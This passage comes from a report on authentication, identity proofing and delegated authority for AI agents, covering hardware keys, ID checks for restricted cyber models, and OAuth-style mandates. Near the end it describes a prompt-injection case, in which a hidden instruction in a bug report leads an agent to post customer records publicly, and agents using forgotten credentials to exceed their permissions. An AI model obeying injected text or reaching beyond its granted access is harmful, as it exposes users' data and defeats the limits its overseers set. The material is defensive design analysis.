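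Yubico replaced Infineon's software with its own in firmware 5.7, released in May 2024. Roche tested two of the newer keys and found neither vulnerable to this attack. Owners cannot update the firmware on older keys, and Yubico, which rated the severity as moderate, did not offer a replacement program. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) also lists some of that company's security keys as affected, and Roche found the same weakness in an Infineon security chip for computers. Infineon patched its software, but the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security certifications. Attestation can show that a device is a certified model, but a certified model can still have flaws.

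Even so, NinjaLab, Roche's employer, advises that using an affected key is safer than using none. An attacker has to obtain and open each victim's key, whereas malware can remotely copy software keys from many computers.

### The costs of requiring hardware

If Mara loses her security key, she loses every passkey on it. WebAuthn has no way to back up private keys, so W3C recommends that services let users register several passkeys, and Yubico advises owning a primary and a backup key. Mara's company would have to buy two keys for each engineer, register both with every service and keep the spare somewhere safe. If a key goes missing, someone has to remove it from each service, because passkeys have no central revocation list. NIST suggests reducing this work by having employees sign in to many services through one company login.

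Attestation can also reduce privacy. If every device had its own attestation key, two services could compare certificates and discover that the same person had an account at both. Manufacturers avoid this by giving many devices the same key, but that increases the damage when someone extracts it. Alternatively, a trusted third party can issue a new certificate for each passkey. Enterprise attestation is deliberately less private, which is easier to justify for a device an employer owns than for a customer's personal phone.

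Strict rules can also exclude people who don't own suitable hardware or whose passkey provider doesn't support attestation. NIST warns that few consumer products offer attestation, so public services that require it are likely to push people toward weaker methods, such as codes sent by text message. A service can avoid much of this problem by requiring hardware keys only for a small group with powerful access, such as administrators who can delete a production database.

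## Checking who someone is before granting access to restricted models

A passkey login shows that the user has the key registered to an account, but not who the user is. Suppose Mara wants to test her company's database with an AI model that can write working attacks on software, and the model's developer allows only security professionals to use it. She could open an account under any name, register a hardware key with valid attestation and pass every later login check. Temoshok and colleagues allow for accounts like this, in which the service has not checked the user's identity and records that it has not.

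Identity proofing links an account to a particular real person by checking the applicant's identity. Temoshok and colleagues consider it important when someone must be accountable for a high-risk action, such as changing how fast a dam releases water.

### From a document to an account

AI developers often hire a specialist company to do the checking. A typical remote check uses the applicant's phone camera and has four steps.

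1. **Document.** Mara photographs her driver's license. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the printed details with those in the barcode. The checker also compares her name, date of birth and license number with a reliable outside record.
2. **Liveness.** Mara takes a selfie. Software looks for evidence of a live person, as opposed to a mask, a printed photo or a screen. It should also detect an *injection attack*, in which a program feeds in fake video in place of the camera's.
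3. **Match.** Software or a trained employee compares the selfie with the portrait on the license.
4. **Enrollment.** The service creates a verified account and registers an authenticator to it, such as a passkey. It also sends a notice to a confirmed address or phone number, so that the real Mara can object if someone else used her license.

If Mara registers her passkey in the same session, the service has good reason to believe that the person who showed the license also controls the passkey. If she registers it later, NIST requires another check, such as a code from the first session or a new biometric comparison. Without this check, someone else could attach a passkey to Mara's verified identity.

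AI developers often check identity only after someone has used an account for months. The check then verifies whoever is logged in, who may be an intruder. NIST requires the user to log in by the strongest method the account has before the account's identity level can be raised.

### How an impostor could pass

NIST sets limits on the errors that automated checks may make.

| Check | Error | Highest rate NIST permits |
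|---|---|---|
| Document | Accepts a forgery | 10% |
| Document | Rejects a genuine document | 10% |
| Liveness | Accepts a spoofed face | Just under 7% |
| Match | Accepts the wrong person | 0.01% |
| Match | Rejects the right person | 1% |

These are upper limits, and a good product may do much better. They also apply to different attackers. A thief with Mara's genuine license passes the document check but has to defeat the liveness and match checks. A forger can put their own photo on a fake license with Mara's details. The forger's face is live and matches the photo, so the strict limit on false matches gives no protection. Mara's details also match official records, so only the document check is likely to catch the fraud.

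Comparing the portrait on a license with the one the licensing agency holds would help confirm someone's identity, but *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that the paid service for checking US licenses does not offer this comparison. The paper also reports that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a license, and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports.

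Temoshok and colleagues warn that every kind of remote identity proofing is vulnerable to forged media to some extent, including a live video call with a trained employee. They require services to look for virtual cameras and to make unpredictable requests during calls, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face. They accept that these defenses will miss some attacks.

Employers have made similar mistakes. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker who was using a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photo. Its staff had interviewed the applicant by video four times and found that the person matched the photo. A background check came back clear because the identity was real, but neither the check nor the interviews established that the identity belonged to the applicant.

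One case cannot show how often such fraud succeeds. NIST requires identity services that follow its guidelines to publish test results, but the help pages where OpenAI and Anthropic explain their ID checks give no error rates. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many false identities these checks accept.

### Identity assurance levels

NIST's identity assurance levels (IALs) describe how thoroughly someone checked a person's identity. They are separate from the authentication levels in the previous section, which describe the strength of a login.

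The IALs depend partly on the quality of the evidence. "Fair" evidence includes a bank or mobile phone account. "Strong" evidence, such as a driver's license, carries a portrait or other biometric and comes from an issuer under regular public oversight. "Superior" evidence, such as an electronic passport, also carries the issuer's digital signature, which a computer can verify.

| Level | Evidence | Setting | Additional threats it is meant to limit |
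|---|---|---|---|
| No proofing | None | None | None |
| IAL1 | One piece, fair or better | Remote or on site, with or without staff | Automated sign-ups, invented identities, misuse of stolen personal data |
| IAL2 | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Same as IAL1 | Basic forgeries, stolen documents, targeted attacks |
| IAL3 | Same as IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the service keeps | On site, with a trained employee present or on video | Advanced forgeries, later denial of responsibility |

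At IAL3, the service keeps the biometric partly to stop people from later denying that they enrolled. This makes IAL3 the best level for accountability, but also the most intrusive.

A high authentication level cannot make up for weak identity proofing. If a forger passes the identity check and then registers a hardware key, the key protects the forger's access to an account in Mara's name.

### OpenAI's programs

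In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organizations called Verified Organization. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that customers would have to complete it before using some future models through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Someone at the organization had to show a government ID from a supported country. OpenAI also limited how many organizations one ID could verify, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

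OpenAI's current help page, *API Organization Verification*, describes two separate checks. Business verification covers the company's legal name, address and registration, and may require proof that the applicant can act for the company. Identity verification covers one individual, who may verify only one account or organization. It does not identify every developer who later uses the organization's account.

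OpenAI runs a stricter program for cybersecurity work, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the default model declined to write an attack for a publicly known flaw, but the same model wrote it for a vetted user. That model declined to run the attack on a live target, while the more permissive GPT‑5.5‑Cyber complied. The company Persona checks individual applicants' government IDs, and OpenAI considers other signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

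OpenAI then tightened the login rules for these accounts in stages.

On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* announced an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts that also protects Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The setting replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys, shortens sessions and alerts users to new logins. It also turns off account recovery by email and text message, which attackers commonly exploit. Users must instead keep backup passkeys, security keys or recovery keys. If they lose all of these, OpenAI's support staff cannot restore access.

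On 1 June 2026, the setting became compulsory for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber who used the most capable and permissive cyber models. They could still use software passkeys. Organizations could instead attest that their single sign-on, the one company login that employees use for many services, included phishing-resistant authentication. "Attest" here means that the organization gives its word, not that it provides the signed device statements described in the previous section.

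In July 2026, OpenAI announced a further requirement for hardware-backed passkeys, which IT Brief UK reported as part of the launch of GPT‑5.6. Members who did not comply by 1 September would keep their ChatGPT accounts but return to standard model access.

On 10 August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* confirmed that every individual account in its Daybreak cybersecurity program would need a hardware security key. It also described two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes some safeguards from general models, and Daybreak Red provides models trained for security work. In OpenAI's own test of advanced cybersecurity requests, GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access, so an impostor with Red access would gain a great deal.

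The hardware rule took effect on 1 September 2026. Yubico (2026) described it as covering all members of Trusted Access for Cyber, but OpenAI's August announcement applied it to individual accounts.

An organization's logins can resist phishing without hardware keys, because synced passkeys resist phishing too. Its employees may therefore log in with weaker credentials than an independent researcher must use. In return, OpenAI can rely on what the employer knows about its staff, although KnowBe4's experience shows that employers can be wrong about their staff.

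The rule for individuals may also have a gap. Members must register a hardware key and a second passkey, which can be a software one, according to *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, an analysis by the market-research firm Forrester. If OpenAI accepts either passkey at login, an attacker can target the software passkey instead of the hardware key.

Members who turn off Advanced Account Security or remove their last qualifying hardware key can lose their approval. To regain it, they have to verify their identity again, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. This is sensible because OpenAI has no other assurance that the person adding a new key is the one it originally checked, but it is inconvenient when OpenAI makes a mistake. The company apologized for an error that forced some users to reapply, and said that reapplying did not guarantee restored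 access.

OpenAI also limited its preview of GPT‑5.6 to partners that the US government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. When such partners are organizations, they are responsible for much of the checking of individual users.

Identity checks cannot establish what a verified person will do with a model. OpenAI also requires legal attestations about use and monitors activity. A verified member could still sell the account and mail the hardware key to the buyer. A later section covers this problem.

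### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity and business checks "for a few use cases". A user may see a verification prompt when trying to use certain capabilities, during routine platform reviews, or for other safety and legal reasons. Persona again handles the process. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and a phone, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organization also provides its legal name, address and registration number.

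Press reports differ on how many Claude users need to show a government ID. In April 2026, TechRadar reported that users would soon need one to use Claude, though it also mentioned "certain capabilities". In June, SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman, the check applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal.

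Anthropic's help page doesn't fully support either version, because it does not require ID from everyone but lists triggers other than appeals. Aciman was discussing a privacy policy change due on 8 July, which may explain the difference. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* also refers to "select users" and notes that Anthropic has not specified the use cases. Without a list of use cases or a count of the people checked, outsiders cannot tell how large the group is.

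Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims on its help page that its ID checks meet a NIST identity assurance level (IAL). A single driver's license would be enough evidence only for IAL1. A passport could support IAL2, but only if the service verifies the digital signature on its chip, which it can't do from a photograph of the page. Both companies refuse mobile driver's licenses, even though these can carry the kind of verifiable digital signature that NIST requires for its top grade of evidence.

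### Objections over privacy and exclusion

An identity check creates a sensitive record. The policy change that SC Media reported covers a scan of the user's ID, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. Users have criticized Persona for retaining data and for its connection to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

Anthropic replies that it does not train models on this data, asks for the minimum it needs and does not copy the images to its own systems. Persona holds the images under a contract that limits their use. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, and may also have to disclose data if it receives a valid legal demand.

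These promises protect better against misuse by Anthropic than against theft, because an attacker who broke into Persona could still take the images. Anthropic says it decides how long to keep the data, but its help page gives no retention period.

Anthropic's age check shows that a company can limit the data it collects to what it needs. Another provider, Yoti, estimates age from a selfie or reads it from an ID, then deletes the data. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. That result would not be enough to trace a cyberattack, because someone has to keep a record that leads to a name. The privacy objection is therefore weaker for checks on access to models that can write attacks than for routine checks on ordinary accounts.

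Identity checks also exclude people. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject damaged or expired documents, and some applicants have no acceptable ID. A document checker that barely met NIST's standard could turn away one in ten people with genuine documents. NIST also requires that no demographic group's biometric error rate be more than 25% higher than the overall rate.

The companies handle rejections differently. Anthropic lets applicants try several times and then contact its staff. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result, though some applicants may be able to retry or appeal, and rejected applicants keep their existing access. In *Organization could not be verified*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described failing verification with a passport, a driver's license and a national ID. The error message suggested an expired session, so the cause may have been technical.

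NIST recommends human help for such cases. A *trusted referee* is a trained employee who can consider unusual circumstances, such as a recent change of name. An *applicant reference* is someone who vouches for the applicant after proving their own identity. Both make identity proofing more accessible, but an impostor could deceive either of them, so NIST requires a record of their role in the decision.

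Hardware keys add another barrier. Besides the cost, Forrester points out that they are not available everywhere and may be hard to use for people with limited dexterity or vision. OpenAI accepts any compatible key and arranged a discount on a pair from Yubico, which extended the offer to ten more countries on the day the rule took effect. These measures lower the barrier but do not remove it for everyone. Some exclusion is also intentional. The FIDO Alliance reports that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on high-risk organizations and jurisdictions at the same time.

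Forrester also notes that software could not run unattended if every API request needed a hardware key, but that if only the first login needs one, a thief can steal the secret the software uses afterwards.

### Proving personhood without giving a name

Some services only need to know that an account belongs to a person and that the same person does not have many other accounts. Adler and colleagues argue that ID checks collect too much information for this purpose. They propose *personhood credentials*, which let people prove that they are human without revealing who they are.

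An issuer must give each person at most one credential of this kind. The issuer and the services that accept the credential must be unable to connect a person's activity across services, even if they share their records.

Suppose a state tax office issues the credentials. Mara proves once that she is a taxpayer who has not yet received one, and her phone stores the credential with a secret number. When she joins an online forum, her phone can calculate a pseudonym from the secret and the forum's name:

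pseudonym = Hash(secret, service name)

The phone also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing the credential or the secret. This is one simple way to build such a system. Adler and colleagues do not endorse a particular design.

If Mara returns to the forum, her phone produces the same pseudonym, so she cannot open a second account or escape a ban. At another service, the name in the formula is different, so her phone produces a different pseudonym and her accounts at the two services cannot be linked.

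The system relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, two limits that Adler and colleagues assert. The first limit protects enrollment only if enrollment includes an offline step, such as an office visit or an inspection of a physical document. If an issuer relied on selfies, enrollment would have the same weaknesses as remote proofing.

Each issuer limits a person to one credential, but one person might obtain five accounts on a forum that accepts five issuers. People can also lend their credentials or have them stolen, so Adler and colleagues call for expiry dates or regular re-authentication. Even then, the proof shows that a person enrolled, not that a person is using the account now. For example, an agent on Mara's phone might be able to present her credential while she sleeps.

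For restricted models, the privacy protection is also a drawback. A developer could ban a pseudonym for misuse but could not learn whether the applicant was a qualified security researcher. If an attack followed, the issuer and the developer could not identify the attacker from the credential, even under a court order. Personhood credentials are better suited to ordinary accounts, where a developer mainly wants to limit each person to one account and make bans last.

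## Giving an agent limited authority that traces back to a person

Coding agents often run under their user's own account. If Mara's agent does, it can use her open session, the database token in her settings files and the keys she uses to reach company servers. The database service then receives commands from the agent that are indistinguishable from hers, even if she passed an identity check and logged in with a hardware-held passkey.

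In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, Fisher and Galluzzo write that people already commonly give agents their credentials. They recommend that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all bound to the identity of whoever operates it. This kind of delegation lets the agent use part of Mara's authority under its own name.

### How agents store credentials today

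Many agents reach other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the agent tools, such as one for querying a database, and often needs a credential for the service those tools use.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), written for the security company Astrix, examined more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers. Of these, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard framework for issuing access tokens. 79% of API keys reached the server through environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches.

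Two later studies examined servers running on the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covered 7,973 servers, of which 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29.00% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports much lower OAuth use, at 34 of 414 audited servers (about 8%). In a wider pool of 640 servers, it found 687 tools that advertised the ability to run operating-system commands and required no credential.

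The samples differ, so these figures do not show a trend. Published code can include programs that one developer runs on one laptop, where a fixed key is the simplest choice. A live server may lack authentication because it offers only public information, but that reason does not apply to a tool that runs commands for anyone who connects.

*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) gives one reason for the fixed keys. MCP added support for OAuth in March 2025, but many of the services behind the tools do not offer it, so users have to supply a long-term API key, often in an insecure configuration file. Some of these files become public. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of the code-sharing site GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid.

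According to a figure that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys. When agents share a key, a service cannot even identify which agent acted.

### A token that names the person and the agent

OAuth lets one service use another on a person's behalf, even after the person has gone offline. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a calendar service that reads a traveler's itinerary from an airline. After the traveler approves the request at the airline, the airline gives the calendar service an access token, so the service never needs the traveler's password.

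An extension from 2020, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, can record who is acting for whom. The *subject* is the person on whose behalf something happens, and the *actor* is the party that does it. For Mara's agent, an exchange could work like this:

1. Mara logs in to her company's login service with her passkey, and the login service issues a token that identifies her.
2. The agent proves its own identity with a separate credential and receives its own token.
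3. The agent's software sends both tokens to the login service and requests access to the staging database.
4. The login service checks whether this agent may act for Mara there. If so, it signs a new token that names both of them.

The contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://db.example.com",
  "sub": "mara",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-7" },
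  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "database_access",
    "locations": ["https://db.example.com/staging"],
    "actions": ["read", "add_column"]
  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "k3Xb...9Qw" },
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472600
}
```

The "sub" field identifies Mara as the subject, and "act" identifies her agent as the actor. The "iss" and "aud" fields give the issuer and the only service that should accept the token. The last two fields are times in seconds that make the token expire ten minutes after the login service issues it.

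The database service can now log that coding-agent-7 acted for Mara. Without the "act" field, the agent would be impersonating her. But an agent that can reach Mara's own credentials, such as her session cookie on the laptop, can skip the exchange and appear as Mara.

The token is also evidence of what the login service decided, because that service signed it. An intruder who controlled the login service could issue a token in Mara's name without her involvement.

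Agents may hand work to other agents, which makes the record harder to verify. Token Exchange can list earlier actors by nesting "act" fields, but services base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but not a longer chain. Several proposals address this. Transaction Tokens, which NIST lists as a specification in development, would carry the limits on a request through a chain of people and agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for an agent's identity, its attestation and the chain of delegation behind it.

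### Narrower permissions and key-bound tokens

Traditional OAuth permissions, called scopes, are short labels such as "database.write". One label may cover every database in a customer's account, which would give a token the same reach as the token in the PocketOS case.

The "authorization_details" field in Mara's token comes from RFC 9396, a 2023 standard called Rich Authorization Requests. The field replaces the label with a structured description of what the agent may do and where. Mara's agent may read tables and add columns in staging, so the database service should refuse requests to delete a table or access production.

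The service has to interpret and enforce these details. Each service defines its own types of permission, so "database_access" in one may not be defined in another. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth has no standard way to match its permissions to an agent's capabilities. A company that uses fifty services may therefore have to describe the same job in many forms.

The "cnf" field contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key, which binds this token to that key under DPoP (RFC 9449). Ganesan points out, however, that MCP's authorization rules use bearer tokens by default and do not specify where an agent's software should keep its keys.

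On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines for organizations in general on protecting access tokens from misuse.

### Using the company login as a broker

Approving every connection separately would be tedious for Mara, and her employer would have little control over what she approved. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) moves the decision to the company's identity provider, which runs its single sign-on. A JWT (JSON Web Token) is a common format for signed tokens like the one above.

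Suppose the agent needs the company's issue tracker, which another firm runs. The agent's application sends the identity provider a signed statement from Mara's login and requests access to the tracker. The identity provider checks company policy and, if the policy allows the connection, signs an assertion addressed to the tracker's authorization server, which exchanges it for an access token. The company can block the agent from the tracker by changing one policy.

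ID-JAG is still a draft, but Ganesan reports that enterprise identity providers have adopted it for agent access and that MCP uses it for company-managed connections. Ganesan also points out that the grant depends on the user's login session and provides no evidence about where the agent runs or how it protects its key. If someone stole Mara's session and requested the same assertion, the identity provider would need another signal to detect the theft.

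Consumers have no employer to play this role, so Fisher and Galluzzo consider consumer agents harder to manage. They argue that a shop or bank has little control over the agent a customer chooses and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

### A delegation signed by the person

South and colleagues want services to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. Their framework builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that handles logins, and uses three tokens.

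- **User's ID token.** The login provider signs this token, which describes Mara. Ordinary logins already use it.
- **Agent-ID token.** This identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- **Delegation token.** Mara signs this token herself. It refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes, and sets out the agent's permissions, when they expire and how to revoke them.

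Mara's signature is the main addition to token exchange. As long as only Mara controls the signing key, a login service cannot produce the delegation token on its own, which matters in a dispute. The framework does not specify how she should protect that key.

Describing the agent in its token can also help a service account for the agent's limits. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal shows it everything, including a video assessment, but the agent can only process text. It produces a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks a standard warning that some information was missing. If the token had included the agent's limits, the portal could have flagged the video for human review.

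Permissions are difficult to write well. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a particular folder. They recommend enforcing resource limits because ordinary software can check them reliably. Mara might write in plain English that the agent may use the project's folders but not the financial ones. A language model would translate this into formal rules, which Mara would review before they took effect. The agent then could not open a forbidden folder, even if it misunderstood its instructions.

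The translation is the weak point. "Financial folders" might or might not include a spreadsheet of supplier prices, and Mara may not notice a mistake in a long list of rules. South and colleagues warn that an attacker could also manipulate the model into writing broader permissions than she intended. Even correct rules may become wrong after the company reorganizes its folders.

They acknowledge that their approach can require a separate sign-in for every service and that the login provider could track which services an agent uses. Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that an agent can present directly, would reveal less to a central provider, but services would have to rebuild functions such as revocation that OpenID Connect already supplies.

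A verifiable delegation could also simplify some legal disputes. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company may be responsible for an agent's act if an outsider reasonably believed the company had authorized it. This doctrine developed for human agents, and South and colleagues consider its application to AI agents uncertain. They discuss Air Canada, which argued unsuccessfully that it was not liable for incorrect information from its website's chatbot. If an agent had a signed delegation, an outsider could check its authority before relying on the agent, and would have less need to argue later about whether the agent had appeared to be authorized.

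### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, from November 2026, builds on South and colleagues' model and specifies how to protect the keys. Ganesan, an independent researcher, has not built a full version and reports no measurements, so the case for its benefits is based only on reasoning about the design.

The design treats the agent as untrustworthy because outside text can influence anything a language model does. The agent never holds a key. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and decides whether to sign. Another program, the runtime, launches the agent and controls its network connections.

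| Key | Holder | Use | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | Mara's own passkey device | Signs the mandate and any later approvals | Long-lived |
| Authenticator identity key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Identifies the authenticator | Life of the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Logs one agent in to one service | Until the mandate ends, or one task in the cloud |
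| Evidence key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Signs records of the agent's actions | Replaced at intervals |

An agent credential key works at only one service, like a passkey. At registration, the authenticator gives the service evidence of how well the hardware protects the key. Ganesan groups this evidence into four levels, from AL0 for a key in software to AL3 for a key in an environment that also isolates the agent's code. These levels are separate from NIST's authentication assurance levels.

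The agent cannot use its credential until Mara signs a *mandate*, a statement that limits what the agent may do. Hers might contain the following terms.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Fingerprint of coding-agent-7's public key |
| Authenticator | The one on Mara's laptop, at AL2 or higher |
| Services and actions | Read and change tables in the staging database; propose changes in the code repository |
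| Needs fresh approval | Delete a table |
| May delegate further | Yes |
| Expires | 6 p.m. today |

Mara can sign this with an ordinary passkey. A hash of the mandate replaces the usual random challenge, so changing any term would invalidate her signature. Another agent cannot reuse the mandate, because it contains the fingerprint of this agent's key.

When the agent later requests an action, the runtime reads the service's address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator. The authenticator checks the mandate, then signs a statement that includes the address, a fresh challenge from the service, the requested action and the mandate's hash. One flag records that the action is within the mandate, and another records whether a human approved this particular action. The service checks all of this before issuing a short-lived, key-bound token.

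The runtime plays the same role as the browser in a passkey login. Suppose a web page persuades the agent to log in at console.example-login.com, the counterfeit console from the phishing example. The agent can request the login but cannot choose the address that goes into the signed statement. The authenticator has no key for the fake site, so the attacker gets no usable signature.

#### Passing on part of a mandate

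If Mara's mandate permits it, her agent can delegate part of its work to another agent under a child mandate. Let *R* be the set of services that the parent mandate permits, *A* the actions, *t* the expiry time and *ℓ* the minimum assurance level. The corresponding terms of the child mandate must satisfy

*R*′ ⊆ *R*, *A*′ ⊆ *A*, *t*′ ≤ *t* and *ℓ*′ ≥ *ℓ*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. For example, Mara's agent could let a testing agent read the staging database until 3 p.m., but could not give it access to production or extend the deadline to midnight. The rule applies at every further step, so no agent in the chain can gain more authority than Mara originally granted. Each agent's key also needs its own attestation.

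The rule works for lists and deadlines but would not be enough for totals. If a mandate allowed the agent to create ten test databases, it could give two helpers an allowance of ten each. Each child mandate would be within the parent's limit, but the helpers could create twenty databases between them. A service would have to keep a shared count to prevent this.

#### Weak points

Secure hardware usually cannot identify the program that requests a signature, so on a laptop the authenticator checks in software whether it launched that program. Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this check. Cloud environments with hardware isolation offer better protection.

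Ganesan analyzes the protocol's security informally and leaves a mathematical check to future work. The design also depends on services accepting the agent's signed statements. If a service doesn't accept them, the authenticator can obtain an old-style token and keep it away from the agent, but the service then cannot verify the mandate.

### Identifying the software or the person

Standards proposals differ on what an agent's identity should be based on. Some treat the agent as a workload, like any other program running in a data center, while others treat its authority as an extension of a person's.

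The workload approach can use SPIFFE, a system that checks the properties of a running process and then issues it a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues rate this the most mature option for authentication, partly because it can distinguish thousands of copies of the same agent without anyone enrolling each one. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues that ordinary account management assumes long-lived human accounts, whereas an agent may exist briefly and serve many users at once. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company, recommended to NIST that the environment an agent runs in should receive the identity and a defined set of capabilities.

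Such a certificate still does not show who sent the agent. Ganesan adds that workload systems have no role for a human approver and do not work well on developers' laptops. These gaps matter most for consequential actions, when someone will want to know who granted the authority.

IETF's *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026) is an Internet-Draft, a proposal rather than a finished standard. It connects every chain of delegation to a "human identity root", the person ultimately responsible for the agent's actions. The draft does not require a universal ID number, so services could determine who authorized an agent without tracking that person everywhere. Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* also ties delegation to a person and narrows permissions at each step. The coalitions quoted in Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better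 Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* want people to be able to authorize specific tasks without exposing their main credentials.

For some agents, it is harder to decide which person the authority should trace back to. A customer-service agent may handle a thousand people's accounts in an hour, and the engineer who deployed it did not decide to issue any particular refund. A nightly job may still run under the authority of someone who left the company months ago. Setting an expiry date on that authority helps, because a current employee then has to renew it.

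The two approaches are compatible. Otsuka and colleagues treat delegated authority as something any agent or workload can carry. In Mara's token, a workload certificate could support the "act" field while her passkey login supports the "sub" field. A company could accept a workload identity and a responsible team for routine queries but require a named person for deletions.

### The state of the standards work

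On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced an Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group. Its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its first vice-chairs came from Amazon, Google and Okta. The group is working on ways for people to delegate actions to agents through phishing-resistant methods, and for services to distinguish a user's actions from an agent's. A separate FIDO group handles payments.

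According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, technical extensions, profiles and best practices are under development. One aim is to let an agent sign in for its user without holding the user's raw credentials, and to let the user revoke that access. In August, Fisher and Galluzzo said FIDO's work on authenticators for agents was still in its early phases.

Work at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is also at an early stage. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), the center's February concept paper proposed a laboratory demonstration with commercially available products, followed by a practical guide. The proposal covered enterprise agents, so it would not directly solve the problem of consumer agents.

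The center has since published a summary of the comments it received and opened an online resource hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI. The center accepts comments on a rolling basis. The page still presents the project's scope, and even the choice of a demonstration, as open questions. NIST followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026) on 27 October. Companies deploying agents today can use OAuth, SPIFFE and key-bound tokens, but they have to decide for themselves how to combine them.

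### Misuse within the mandate

Suppose Mara's mandate lets her agent read customer records and post comments on a public issue tracker, both of which are reasonable for fixing bugs. The agent opens a bug report in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to paste the customer records into a comment. This is *prompt injection*, an attack that places instructions in text an AI system reads. If the agent follows the instruction, it will make the records public using genuine credentials and permitted services, and each action will be within the mandate.

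Ganesan accepts that an attacker can misuse the services a mandate permits. The design limits the damage, because the agent cannot delete production tables or log in to a service that Mara left out of the mandate. But the mandate authorizes each action separately, and here the harm comes from combining two actions. Mara could reduce the risk by using separate agents, so that the one that can access customer records cannot post in public. But she would have to notice the dangerous combination first, and she would lose some of the convenience of having one agent do the whole job.

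The limits also fail if the agent can reach other credentials. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file. If the same token had been on Mara's laptop, a carefully written mandate would not have stopped her agent from using it. A company that introduces delegation must also find and revoke the old keys.

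After a leak through the issue tracker, the signed mandate would show that Mara gave the agent access to both services, but not that she wanted the records published or who wrote the malicious instruction. If she had listed public comments among the actions that need her fresh approval, she would have had a chance to stop the post.

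## Signing off one particular action

Mara's mandate may require her fresh approval before the agent does something with serious consequences, such as deleting a table. Many services already use a form of *step-up approval*, in which the user authenticates again before a sensitive action. For example, the service might allow the deletion only after Mara touches her security key.

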